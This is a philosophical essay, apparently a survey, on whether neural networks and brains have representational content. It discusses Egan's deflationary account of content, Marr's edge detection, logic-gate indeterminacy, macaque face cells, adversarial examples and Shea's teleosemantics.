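The more modest argument also has a gap. Even if networks with accurate representations succeed far more often than networks without them, a successful network probably lacks them if they are rare enough to begin with. Suppose that 90 per cent of networks with accurate representations succeed, compared with 10 per cent of networks without them, and that only 10 networks in 1,000 have accurate representations. Then 9 of those 10 succeed, along with 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 108 successful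 networks (8 per cent) have accurate representations.

Defenders of the argument can estimate how many networks have accurate representations by counting how many succeed. If 90 per cent of networks with accurate representations succeed, 10 per cent of the others do, and 500 in 1,000 succeed overall, then 500 have accurate representations. Of those, 450 succeed, which is 90 per cent of all the successes. But the 10 per cent figure is still an assumption. If networks often succeed without representing what we think they represent, the argument fails.

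Two of its defenders, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, have since weakened the conclusion. In *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), they argue only that success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which would be representations if they were *about* anything. They consider this more plausible than their earlier argument for full representations, and say that even anti-realists can accept it. But quasi-representations have no content, so they can't be wrong about anything.

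### Training keeps whatever works

Bas van Fraassen replied to Putnam in 1980 that the success of science is no miracle, because only the successful theories survive. The reply seems to fit neural networks even better than it fits theories. Training reduces a network's error on the training examples, so the trained network does well on them, but it might only have memorised them.

Realists answer that selection explains why we have successful networks but not what makes any one of them successful. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin compared theories to Wimbledon finalists. The qualifying rounds explain why the finalists are all great players, but to explain why a particular finalist is great, we have to mention things like her serve. Similarly, something about a particular network must explain how it gets new cases right.

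But this "something" may not be what we hoped. Suppose we train the simulated rat in mazes where the food always lies beside the brighter wall. It learns to turn towards the light and finds the food in hundreds of new mazes built the same way. Its success is no miracle, and its activations do correspond to something in the world, but that something is brightness. If we moved the lamp to another wall, the rat would go the wrong way. We can't use the "no miracles" argument to determine whether the network is tracking brightness or the food's location, because both predict success until the lamp moves.

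Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained an image-recognition network to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using small patches of tissue images from one Dutch hospital. They tested it on slides not used in training, some from the same hospital and some from another that prepared and stained its slides differently. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen cancerous patch above a healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. Over five training runs, it averaged 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

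The 0.98 alone is weak evidence of what the network had learned, even though the slides were new, because the network might have relied on the colour that the first hospital's stain gives cancerous tissue. The 0.94 is better evidence, because a network that relied mainly on one hospital's methods should have done much worse at the other. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the network had learned patterns common to both hospitals, along with some specific to the first. The experiment doesn't identify those patterns, and the small drop in score is only indirect evidence that any were specific to one hospital.

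They also measured how far each new patch lay from the training patches in the network's activation space. The patches the network got wrong were typically almost twice as far away as those it got right. Since the network succeeded mostly on patches whose activations were similar to those of its training examples, Pizzochero and Ratti argue that there is no miracle for the realist to explain. Networks hardly ever succeed if we count only truly novel predictions, and if we also count correct answers at a new hospital, the selection of patterns during training already explains the success.

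The selection explanation does show that the network's success is no miracle, but this weakens the realist's argument less than it seems to. According to that explanation, training selected a network that responds to patterns found in cancerous tissue at both hospitals. This is a correspondence between the network and the world. Selection explains how the network came to have it, and the correspondence explains why the network does well at the new hospital. However, the realist can no longer infer from an impressive score alone that the network has the content we would like it to have. Correspondence is also not enough for representation, since rust corresponds to the presence of water without representing it.

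### Success at predicting and success at explaining

A network's success at prediction is some evidence about how the network relates to the world. Interpretability researchers' success at explaining how a network works supports a different conclusion. If their explanation predicts what goes on inside the network, that is evidence about how the explanation relates to the network.

A network's success in dealing with its surroundings and our success in explaining the network can each occur without the other. A network may diagnose cancer very well even if every published account of how it works is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a good explanation concerns a network that does modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers explained this network well at every layer, but its task involves only numbers, so their success is no evidence that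 it represents anything in its surroundings.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise the difference and use the "no miracles" argument again to address it. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* if the steps it describes closely match the network's activations at each layer. Giving the same final answers is not enough. They argue that it would be a miracle if an explanation predicted the activations very well throughout without roughly describing what the network is really doing.

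This is plausible as a claim about the network's algorithm, but it gives little support to claims about what the network represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that every network has a trivial explanation, a complete record of its arithmetic on a given input. That record matches every activation perfectly but includes nothing about the world. So matching the activations can't show that a direction in the network represents cancer or anything else. They also require the activations to behave like representations when researchers intervene on them, and the evidence that the activations represent something has to come from those interventions.

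## How can a theory explain cognition with mathematical contents alone?

Frances Egan thinks a good explanation of cognition can do without content about the world. A complete record of a network's arithmetic also lacks such content, but few people would call it a good explanation. On Egan's *deflationary account*, a theory of vision or reaching has to state which mathematical function part of the brain computes, how it does so, and what the animal's surroundings are normally like. In her view, when scientists add that some neurons represent an edge or a hand, they are helping people follow the theory.

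*Precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026) summarizes Egan's 2025 book in three claims. The first is that a brain state can represent a coffee cup without standing in any special "representation relation" to the cup. The second is that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. The third is that people's reasons for attributing content are always partly practical. But she thinks vehicles, the states that carry content, are as real as genes. Molecular biologists group different chemical structures because they help produce the same proteins, and neuroscientists can similarly group patterns of firing by what they do in the brain.

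### An adder

Egan's standard example is a device that adds. Suppose a circuit has two input wires and one output wire. When one input is at about 1 volt and the other is at about 1.5 volts, the output is at about 2.5 volts. To describe this as adding 2 and 3, we need two mappings.

The *realisation function* maps physical states to types of vehicle. The voltage on a wire varies slightly between occasions, but 0.95 volts and 1.05 volts have nearly the same effect, so we can treat both as one type, s₁. Voltages near 1.5 are type s₂, and voltages near 2.5 are type s₃.

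The *interpretation function* maps types of vehicle to numbers. Here it maps s₁ to 2, s₂ to 3 and s₃ to 5. Inputs of types s₁ and s₂ cause an output of type s₃, just as 2 and 3 add up to 5.

One match is not enough, because many other functions also take 2 and 3 to 5, such as multiplying them and subtracting 1. So we have to try other inputs. On the same scale, 0.5 volts maps to 1 and 2 volts maps to 4. These inputs should again produce about 2.5 volts if the circuit adds, but 1.5 volts, which maps to 3, if it multiplies and subtracts 1.

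Once the match holds over enough cases, we can say that the input states represent the two numbers and the output state represents their sum. Egan calls these numbers *mathematical contents*, and they allow for a kind of error. If a worn part makes the output rise to 3 volts when the inputs map to 2 and 3, the circuit has misrepresented the sum as 6. But the circuit has no *cognitive content*, which is content about things in the world. It would work the same way in a shop till or a vote counter.

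### Finding an edge and reaching for a cup

David Marr's theory of vision is a more realistic example. An early stage of vision takes in the brightness at each point of the image on the retina and computes how the brightness changes across the image. This is the calculation that Kirchhoff thought too idealised to be true of a brain. In full, it is:

∇²(G ∗ I), where G(x, y) = (1/2πσ²) e^(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) and ∇² = ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y²

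Here x and y give a position in the image. The blur replaces the brightness at each point with a weighted average of the brightness around it, in which nearer points count more. A larger σ gives a wider blur.

For a single row of pixels without the blur, we can again use the crude version, which adds the brightness of each pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel's own.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
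|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | – | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 | – |

For the third pixel the result is 10 + 50 − 20 = 40, and for the fourth it is 10 + 50 − 100 = −40. Marr called the point between them, where the sign changes, a *zero-crossing*. If the brightness rose evenly, as it might on a wall lit from one side, the row could be 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, and all the second differences would be 0. So the calculation distinguishes sudden changes in brightness from gradual ones.

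Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's 2005 theory of how we reach for things has the same character. Suppose you want to pick up a cup. According to the theory, your brain first computes where your hand is, partly from the angles of your joints. It then computes

Xt − Xee = Xdv

where Xt is the position of the target, Xee is the position of the hand (the "end effector") and Xdv is the difference between them. If the hand is 10 cm to the right and 20 cm ahead, and the cup is 35 cm to the right and 50 cm ahead, the difference is 25 cm to the right and 30 cm forward. Finally, the brain works out which changes in the joint angles will move the hand by that amount. It keeps updating the difference during the movement, until the difference reaches zero.

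Egan points out that a sailor could use the same subtraction to get to buried treasure, given the positions of the ship and the treasure relative to the home port. Xu's mice could also have used it to get from one feeding site to the other.

Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, explains why it helps to know which mathematical function a system computes. Mathematicians already understand subtraction and smoothing well, so when we recognise one of them in the brain, a confusing set of inputs and outputs starts to make sense. We can also predict what the system will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

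Some philosophers of science, known as the new mechanists, think this is not yet an explanation. David Kaplan holds that a model explains a capacity only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism responsible. Otherwise, he thinks, we can't distinguish a model of how the brain does something from a model of how it might do it. Egan replies that finding the function can explain a capacity before anyone knows which neurons are involved. She agrees that a complete theory would also include the mapping from neural states to the function. Her position seems reasonable, although until we have the mapping we should be less confident that we have the right function.

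### Why the theory is supposed to be enough

Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, lists five parts of what she calls the *theory proper*:

1. the mathematical function that the system computes
2. the algorithm by which it computes the function
3. the structures that the algorithm maintains, which are the vehicles
4. the processes that operate on those structures
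5. the *ecological component*, which consists of general facts about the system's normal environment, such as which outside conditions usually go with which inner states.

The first four parts describe the system in any environment, even one where it would be useless. Computing a function is not the same as seeing, so we need the fifth part to explain why this calculation helps an animal to see. In our environment, sharp changes in brightness that appear in the same place at several widths of blur usually mark something physically significant, such as the edge of one surface in front of another or a change in a surface's slant, shade or lighting.

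Shimon Ullman's 1979 theory of how we see the shape of a moving object depends even more obviously on the environment. The visual system takes three views of four points that don't lie in one plane, and computes the only rigid shape that fits all three. This works because most objects keep their shape when they move, and it would work badly if most objects changed shape as they moved.

Suppose we want to explain how an animal avoids walking into a wall. The function and the algorithm explain why a zero-crossing appears at a certain place in its visual system when light from the wall reaches its eyes. The ecological component explains why there is usually a real boundary in the corresponding direction. The later processes explain how the zero-crossing affects the animal's legs. On Egan's view, facts like these fully explain the animal's success, and none of them is the fact that the zero-crossing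 *represents* the edge of the wall.

She thinks mathematical contents also explain failure. An Ames room has a distorted shape but looks like an ordinary room from one viewpoint, so people misjudge its layout. Their visual systems compute the same functions as in an ordinary room, but the results no longer correspond to the room's layout in the usual way. We can explain the mistake without describing any inner state as false.

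The ecological component differs from content, though a realist may suspect, as with Gómez Sánchez's "indication", that it is content under another name. It can include many correlations at once, while content has to be one thing rather than another. The state that triggers a frog's tongue, for example, correlates with flies, frog food, and small dark moving things, any of which it might represent. Egan thinks a scientist might choose *fly* to explain the frog's place in its habitat, *frog food* to explain how the state helps it survive, and *small dark moving thing* to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works.

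Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that even if we can't say exactly what a state represents, it may still represent something, and that some answers are clearly worse than others. Egan accepts the second point. In her example, nobody could justify saying that a system's states represent share prices unless those states tracked the stock market. Both agree that the facts rule out most contents, but they disagree about what to say when several are left.

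Orlandi could say that the frog's state has a rather unspecific content, but this makes it unclear when the frog has made a mistake. If a frog snaps at a metal pellet, it has made a mistake if its state means *fly* or *frog food*, but not if it means *small dark moving thing*. If nothing about the frog determines which of these its state means, nothing about the frog determines whether it misrepresented the pellet. This is a good argument for Egan's view of the frog, but it supports her broader claim, that *all* attributions of content are partly pragmatic, only if other cases are like the frog's.

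### What a gloss is for

Egan calls the attribution of cognitive content a *gloss*, meaning an informal characterisation. Its main purpose is to connect the theory with the question that prompted it, and she calls content the "connective tissue" between the two. People ask how we see where things are, and the theory's answer is about zero-crossings. Adding that zero-crossings represent edges makes it obvious why this is an answer.

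A gloss also lets us classify the system's states as accurate or mistaken. If we say that a state represents the edge of an object, it is accurate when such an edge causes it and mistaken when a shadow does, even though the computation may be the same in both cases.

Egan gives two further uses for these labels. Labeling the stages of a long calculation with what they are about makes it easier to keep track of. Early in a project, a label can also stand in for something researchers have yet to find. They might speak of "whatever represents edges" before they know which cells are involved or what function those cells compute.

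Egan invented a story about a textbook to show how practical considerations can affect the choice of content. In the story, a device called Visua helps creatures on Earth see, partly because its states correlate with the edges of objects. Light behaves differently on another planet, Twin Earth, so the states of an identical device there correlate with shadows, which are just as useful for seeing what is where. When a publisher wants one edition for both planets, the author writes that the device represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall sharply. Readers dislike the strange word and need an appendix to get back to their original question about how they see.

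The story shows that writers choose their words to suit their readers, but it doesn't show that content depends on readers. A realist can accept all of it, because the device on Earth tracks edges, the one on Twin Earth tracks shadows, and "edgedow" is a less specific word that covers both.

### The same device in an ear

Egan also imagines moving Marr's filter into an auditory system, where it would compute the same function. The numbers 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 might then be the loudness of a sound at successive moments, and the zero-crossing would mark the moment when a noise began. The vehicles and their mathematical contents would be the same, but scientists would give the vehicles different cognitive contents. Egan concludes that the vehicles do not have their cognitive contents essentially. She finds it plausible that each of our senses contains a filter of this kind.

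Orlandi objects that this begs the question. The states in the eye and the ear may be of different kinds because they do different jobs. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where we put it and what it measures there.

Egan can call the two filters the same kind of *computing* device, since she defines the kind by the function computed, but this doesn't make their content any less real. If a barometer serves as an altimeter in an aeroplane and reads 200 metres too high, the pilot has a problem whatever anyone is trying to explain. Content can vary with a device's surroundings without depending on our interests. So the thought experiment supports Egan's claim that content is not essential to vehicles, but she needs arguments like the one about the frog to show that content is partly pragmatic. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan uses such an argument against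 Shea, whose theory, she says, also relies on pragmatic considerations to arrive at one definite content.

### Is mathematical content really content?

In 2018, Egan wrote that mathematical content is "essential to the computational characterization of the mechanism", because a device that computed a different function would be a different computational device. But in the 2026 précis she wrote that there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors", and that mathematical content, like all other content, has a "pragmatic rationale".

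Egan already said in her 2014 paper, *How to think about mental content*, that states have their mathematical contents essentially, and that these contents have a pragmatic rationale because theorists prefer to describe the brain with functions they already understand. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she describes mathematical content as a "trivial consequence" of saying that a system computes a function. Her realism is about the causal organisation that we use the function to describe.

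Orlandi reports the book's comparison with measuring mass. When we say that an object has a mass of seven grams, we use a number to pick out a physical property. The numbers capture real relations between the object's mass and other masses, but the object isn't *about* the number seven. Orlandi reasonably asks why we should call mathematical content "content" at all.

It might be clearer to say that causal organisation and the environment explain cognition, and that mathematics describes that organisation. Egan would then not need to explain how a neuron comes to be about a number. But she would also have little to say to William Ramsey, who wants to know what makes a state a representation and not a mere link in a causal chain. She answers that we assign it a content. Ramsey might well complain that this explains representation away. Egan thinks any successful explanation of representation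 in more basic terms will give this impression, just as biochemical explanations of life seem to leave out the "vital force".

### How do scientists find the vehicles?

Egan's position depends on firmly distinguishing vehicles, which she takes to be real, from their contents. William Bechtel argued in 2016 that neuroscientists do not work this way. In his view, the researchers who discovered place cells, and later cells that respond to the direction of a rat's head, were trying to find out what the cells represent. Egan answered that they were trying to find out which conditions make the cells fire and how the firing affects behaviour. Once they know that, she thinks, saying that the cells represent those conditions adds nothing of theoretical importance.

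Mace and Roskies take the objection further in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* (2026). A brain contains a great many signals, and nothing marks which of them are vehicles. So experimenters choose a variable, such as the appearance of a cue or some feature of a stimulus, and look for neural activity that correlates with it. They provisionally take the activity to represent the variable and propose a computation, then revise the vehicle, the content and the computation together. They may decide, for example, that the timing of a neuron's spikes matters more than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies conclude that if scientists can find vehicles only by assigning contents, then putting the vehicles inside the theory and the contents outside it is a merely verbal manoeuvre.

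In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees with them about how the research proceeds, but she says that experimental variables are "objective determinants of content, not content itself". In her view, the usually causal relation between neural activity and a stimulus belongs to the theory proper. Researchers may begin with a provisional content, but it is a placeholder for the theory they are still developing. She also argues for keeping content out of the finished theory because scientists want the theory to hold in other environments, including ones where the content that helped them develop it would not apply.

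This is a good reply to the argument from discovery. Geneticists discovered a gene in fruit flies by tracking which flies had white eyes, but eye colour is not part of the gene. Similarly, suppose an experimenter plots a neuron's firing against a rat's position and finds that the neuron fires mostly in one corner of a box. This correlation doesn't imply that firing elsewhere is an error, so the experimenter has not yet given the firing a content, which would need a condition for accuracy.

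The reply works less well against the suggestion that there may be no single correct way to pick out the vehicles. Causal facts can settle some disputes about vehicles. If experimenters can change the timing of a neuron's spikes without changing their rate, and the rat then takes a different path, the timing matters. When Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that content determines which function a circuit computes, Egan likewise replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts about the circuit are enough.

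But there may be cases that no experiment could settle. Suppose we can treat the same activity as one population of a thousand cells or as ten populations of a hundred, and both descriptions predict the rat's behaviour equally well. Any change to the large population is also a change to the smaller ones, so we can't intervene on one without changing the other. We would have to choose the description that better suited our purposes, just as Egan thinks we do with the frog. Mace and Roskies think vehicles are radically indeterminate in general. If they are right, pragmatism about both vehicles and content would be more attractive. Egan needs such cases to be rare, or at least needs the rival descriptions to imply the same underlying causal organisation.

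## Does content about the world explain anything the mathematics leaves out?

When you reach for a cup and your hand goes past it, Egan's explanation is that your brain calculated too large a difference between the position of your hand and the position of the cup. Marco Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, objects that a wrong calculation explains a miss only if the numbers stand for something that matters to the task. Getting the square root of 75 wrong doesn't explain why someone missed a cup unless the 75 is, say, an estimate of how far away the cup is. But then the brain seems to represent a distance and not just a number.

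Egan can answer that the state we map to 75 normally occurs when the cup is at a certain distance. This correlation belongs to the ecological component of her theory, so she doesn't have to explain the miss with numbers alone. It is harder to say whether the mathematics, the causal facts about the system, and the correlations between its states and its surroundings together leave anything unexplained. Her critics have offered several cases where they think something is left out.

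### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit that takes voltages as input and produces a voltage as output. One such gate has a low output when both inputs are low, and a high output otherwise. To say which logical function it computes, we have to decide which voltage stands for "true".

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
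| high | low | high | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| low | high | high | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

A gate whose output is high exactly when at least one input is high computes OR if high means true, and AND if low means true.

Facchin concludes that mathematical content is just as indeterminate as content about the world. Adding more circuitry doesn't remove the indeterminacy. If we attach another gate that swaps high and low, the pair computes "not OR" on one labelling and "not AND" on the other. The labels don't have to be mathematical, either. A device that adds numbers from 1 to 9 also maps pairs of US presidents to presidents, so that Jackson (the seventh) and Harrison (the ninth) give Lincoln (the sixteenth).

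Facchin adds that without determinate contents, the gate's states can't misrepresent anything, but that doesn't follow here. Suppose the gate breaks and gives a low output when one input is high and the other is low. If high means true, it has computed "true OR false" as false. If low means true, it has computed "false AND true" as true. Both are mistakes, so swapping the labels doesn't change when the gate goes wrong. By contrast, whether a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a metal pellet depends on which content we choose.

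According to Shagrir, Egan dismisses odd interpretations like the presidential one because they explain nothing, whereas mathematical content is supposed to describe the causal organisation behind a capacity. Shagrir replies with a case in which the OR and AND interpretations both seem to explain something. Two robot arms each have pressure sensors on the left and right of the grip, connected to a gate like ours. In the first arm, pressure makes a sensor's voltage high and a high output moves the arm, so pressure on either side is enough to move it. In the second, pressure makes the voltage low and a low output moves the arm, so it moves only when there is pressure on both sides. We would explain the first arm's behaviour with OR and the second's with AND, although the gates are identical. Shagrir thinks the difference lies in what the voltages represent.

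Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant facts outside the gate are causal, not semantic. This seems right, because an engineer who knew how pressure changes the voltages and how the output drives the motor could predict every movement of either arm without deciding what any voltage represents.

Her answer creates a problem, though. When she imagined moving Marr's edge filter from an eye to an ear, she relied on its computing the same function in both places. But if a gate computes OR in one arm and AND in another, its function depends partly on what we attach to it. She could say instead that OR and AND are two descriptions of the same causal organisation, and that the theory needn't single out either one. Shagrir points out that mathematical content would then be a gloss too. Since Egan now says that mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale like any other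 content, she may be able to accept that.

A similar problem affects vehicles, which Egan needs to be real. Suppose a gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes AND if we group medium with low, and OR if we group medium with high. But if we connect the output to a motor that starts at medium voltage, medium and high have the same effect, which is a good causal reason to group them. If nothing connected to the gate responds to medium as it does to either high or low, we should say there are three types of vehicle.

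In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) use indeterminacy to defend the view that what our mental states mean affects what we do. Some philosophers deny this because computations run the same way whatever their states mean. Harbecke and Shagrir reply that the same physical state can realise several computations, so content can be causally relevant even if no computation is sensitive to it. The robot arms wouldn't show that content is causally relevant, because the wiring already accounts for everything the arms do.

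### Two kinds of face cell

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists sometimes have to tell cells apart by content because the cells all compute the same function. His example is Chang and Tsao's (2017) experiment on macaque monkeys, reported in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*.

Chang and Tsao marked 58 points on each of 200 photographs of faces. The positions of the points gave each face's *shape*. They then warped the photographs so that the points moved to their average positions. The remaining differences between the faces, such as skin texture, were differences in *appearance*. They found the 25 dimensions along which shape varied most and the 25 along which appearance varied most, so that 50 numbers could describe a face. They used these dimensions to generate 2,000 new faces and recorded how 205 cells responded to them.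 The cells were in "face patches", which are areas of the visual cortex that respond strongly to faces. Of the 205 cells, 106 were in the middle face patches and 99 were in a patch further forward.

The firing rate of each cell depended on a *dot product*, in which we multiply two lists of numbers item by item and add up the results. In the notation of *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, the rule is

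r = c · f + c₀

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of numbers describing the face, c is the cell's *preferred axis*, and c₀ is a constant.

Suppose we describe a face with two numbers, its width and the darkness of its skin, both relative to the average. A cell with the axis (3, 0) and a constant of 10 responds to the face (2, 1) with 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 10 = 16 spikes a second. A cell with the axis (0, 3) and the same constant responds with 0 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 10 = 13. If we darken the skin from 1 to 4, the first cell still gives 16, but the second gives 22.

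Chang and Tsao tested this directly. For each cell they tested, they built faces that looked very different from one another but had the same position along the cell's axis, and the cell responded to them almost equally.

Cells in the middle patches mostly preferred shape, and those in the forward patch mostly appearance. Chang and Tsao wrote that the difference between the patches lay in the axes, "not in the coding scheme". Heemskerk concludes that they classified the cells by what the cells represent, since every cell computes a dot product. (He swaps the regions at one point, but this doesn't affect his argument.)

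Heemskerk expects the obvious reply that the axis is part of the function. Doubling and tripling are different functions, although both are multiplication, and "three times the first number" is a different function from "three times the second". He answers that no mathematical principle determines which numbers an axis contains. Experimenters get them by observing how a cell responds to real features of faces, and if we leave those features out, we can learn very little from the numbers about how a monkey recognises anyone.

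The way experimenters find a cell's axis doesn't explain why the cell has that axis, which presumably depends on its connections with other neurons. But Heemskerk is right that (3, 0) is uninformative until we know that the first number is for width. If we had listed skin colour first, we would have written the same cell's axis as (0, 3). This is the problem of AND and OR again, and we can solve it the same way, by looking at what the cell's inputs are connected to. Egan includes such connections in the ecological component. So the face cells show that explaining recognition requires relating cells to the world, but we may be able to relate them without appealing to content.

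Heemskerk thinks the ecological component is too loose for this, because a cell's firing correlates with too many things. Faces usually come with hands, for instance, but hands play no part in recognising faces. He would narrow the candidates to what the rest of the brain can decode. He imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, and later neurons that treat any rate above 50 as 50. The rest of the brain could not use the firing to distinguish the colours, although a scientist with an electrode could.

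Any claim about what a cell represents should probably meet this restriction. But what later neurons respond to is another causal fact, which Egan can add to her theory. To show that a cell has content, we also need cases in which its firing is a mistake, and we can't tell from this experiment when a face cell would be wrong. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the firing of about 200 cells and thought the brain probably uses a similar method, but they did not show that it does, and Heemskerk agrees that this needs more testing. In a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) rejected the claim that the paper had "cracked the code" of face recognition.

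Heemskerk also tries to show that content matters by imagining a case in which it changes. All faces become flat, like a mannequin's, but each gives off its own sound, and the shape cells now respond to the sounds. The monkey either can no longer recognise faces or has to do so by a different method, so Heemskerk concludes that the new content has made a difference. But the cells also have new causes, and we can't tell whether the causes or the content made the difference.

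He concedes a lot to Egan. He takes only "shape" and "appearance", in Chang and Tsao's technical senses, to be part of the theory, and he agrees that scientists are only adding a gloss when they say that one of these cells represents a *face*.

More recent work by Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, suggests that face cells don't have a single fixed axis. The team recorded from face cells in three macaques that looked at photographs of more than a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects. Until about 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the cells responded to it along roughly the same axes as they did to objects, and these axes distinguished faces from everything else. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the axes changed. In one middle patch, 62 per cent of the cells analysed clearly reversed their preferences along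 the main dimensions, and the cells began to respond to finer differences between faces. No such change occurred for other objects. A decoder trained on the early responses failed completely to reconstruct the faces from the later ones.

So Egan has to specify a time when assigning a function to a face cell, and Heemskerk has to do the same when assigning it a content. Shi and colleagues describe the change as a switch from detecting that something is a face to discriminating which face it is. That description is much easier to grasp than a list of old and new axes for every cell, and it explains why the cells would change together. But it describes the task the cells help with, and Egan has always accepted that we describe tasks in terms of things in the world.

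### Images that fool classifiers

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network mislabels it with high confidence. Researchers described the problem in 2013 and have since found that changing a single pixel is sometimes enough.

Facchin thinks mathematical contents can't explain why adversarial examples fool image classifiers. Engineers build these classifiers to compute a known function, which takes the numbers in an image and gives a probability for each label, yet adversarial examples still surprised them. An image that fools one network will also often fool others in the same way, even if they have different weights and numbers of layers. Facchin argues that if mathematical contents explained the errors, similar errors should go with similar mathematical contents, and here they don't.

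The engineers' surprise is weak evidence, because we can know what kind of function a network computes without knowing what it does with every image. A simple classifier shows how imperceptible changes can add up. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of 1 or −1, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above 0. A picture of a dog scores −50. We then raise every pixel with a weight of 1 by 0.01 and lower every pixel with a weight of −1 by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 to the total, so the score rises by 100, to 50, and the classifier answers "cat". If we had chosen the direction of each change at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, typically moving the total by only about 1. We can explain the mistake with this arithmetic, without saying that anything represents a cat.

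It's harder to explain why the same image fools different networks. Part of the answer may be that networks with different weights can compute nearly the same function, just as 2(x + y) and 2x + 2y always give the same result. But that still leaves the question of why separately trained networks agree about such odd images.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right label but can be reversed by tiny changes. To test the idea, they altered photographs to fool a network, labelled them with the network's wrong answers, and trained a new network on them. A picture that looked to people like a dog might be labelled "cat". The new network still did much better than chance on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained something that really is correlated with cats. If most networks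 learn these patterns, the same alterations should fool them.

Facchin thinks this explanation relies on content about the world, partly because whether a feature is robust depends on which images people consider similar. But if so, this helps Egan, who thinks our interests affect how we describe a system's content. She can also count the correlation between these patterns and cats as part of the ecological component. Facchin doubts that this component can help, because the same images fool networks trained on different pictures. But different collections of cat photographs presumably contain many of the same patterns.

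Suppose a state inside the network responds to one of these patterns, and an altered photograph of a dog contains that pattern. If the state represents *cat*, it misrepresents the dog. If it represents the pattern, it is accurate, and only the final label is wrong. We know the label is wrong because the engineers trained the network to label animals, but that doesn't settle which content the internal state has, and the same problem arises with the frog and the metal pellet.

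Facchin also points out that people, unlike networks, are normally immune to adversarial examples. The difference may not be absolute. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) presented evidence that such images can fool people who have very little time to look at them. When Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people altered images and asked which label a machine would choose, people answered correctly well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks don't distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. For example, a plush tiger looks like a tiger, but hardly anyone thinks it is one.

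This explanation in terms of content is attractive because it covers both the networks' mistakes and people's ability to predict them. But Zhou and Firestone measured people's guesses, not what happens inside a network. To support their explanation, we would need to find separate states in people for "looks like a tiger" and "is a tiger", and show that the networks have only one such state. And if people make the same mistakes when they are rushed, they may normally avoid them simply by doing more processing.

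### What made the behaviour stick?

Shea's realism doesn't depend on finding something that the causal facts leave out. He thinks that content *is* a matter of causal facts, though more of them than Egan mentions. On his theory, a state represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps explain, in the right way, how the system's behaviour became established, for example through natural selection or learning. A state R correlates with a condition C if C is more probable when R occurs:

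P(C | R) > P(C)

This is easy to satisfy, so the history of the behaviour has to do most of the work of choosing one content.

Egan's first objection is that the choice of content is pragmatic after all. Shea prefers *nutritious flying object* to the other candidate contents for the frog's state because it directly explains why snapping helped frogs to survive. If we said *small dark moving thing*, we would have to add that most such things around frogs are food. Egan replies that the state's correlations with all the candidates are equally objective, and that only our taste for simple, transparent explanations favours one of them.

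Shea answers with the example of a rat in a maze. The rat found food by setting off in a certain direction from a place, L, so it learned to go that way. One of its place cells fires when it is at L. This firing also correlates with a little black dot on the floor and with certain landmarks being visible at certain angles. But the rat reached the food because it started from L, and the dot and the view were only signs of where it was.

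We can check this by imagining changes. If someone had wiped the dot off the floor and the rat had set off in the same direction, it would still have reached the food. If someone had moved both the rat and the dot to another part of the maze, the same direction would probably have led it somewhere else. The same is true of the view. These are facts about the maze, so the choice of L doesn't just reflect a taste for simple explanations. Shea makes a similar point about texts. Longer texts tend to be harder to explain, but their length depends on how many words they have, not on how hard they are to explain.

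Shea says the same of the frog. Frogs survived because there was a fly where they snapped, and it made no difference that the fly was black. He admits that it may be unclear whether the content is *fly* or *flying nutritious object*. But a metal pellet is neither, so a frog that snaps at one has made a mistake either way. If he is right, the frog's evolutionary history determines whether it misrepresented the pellet.

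Egan could still ask why the causes of survival should matter more than the causes of neural firing. She discusses Karen Neander's view that a state in toads means *moving wormlike stimulus* because that best describes what makes certain cells in a toad's brain fire. What makes the cells fire is also an objective fact about causes, but using it to assign content changes what counts as a mistake. If a toad snaps at a moving strip of card, its state is accurate on Neander's view, even though the toad gets no food.

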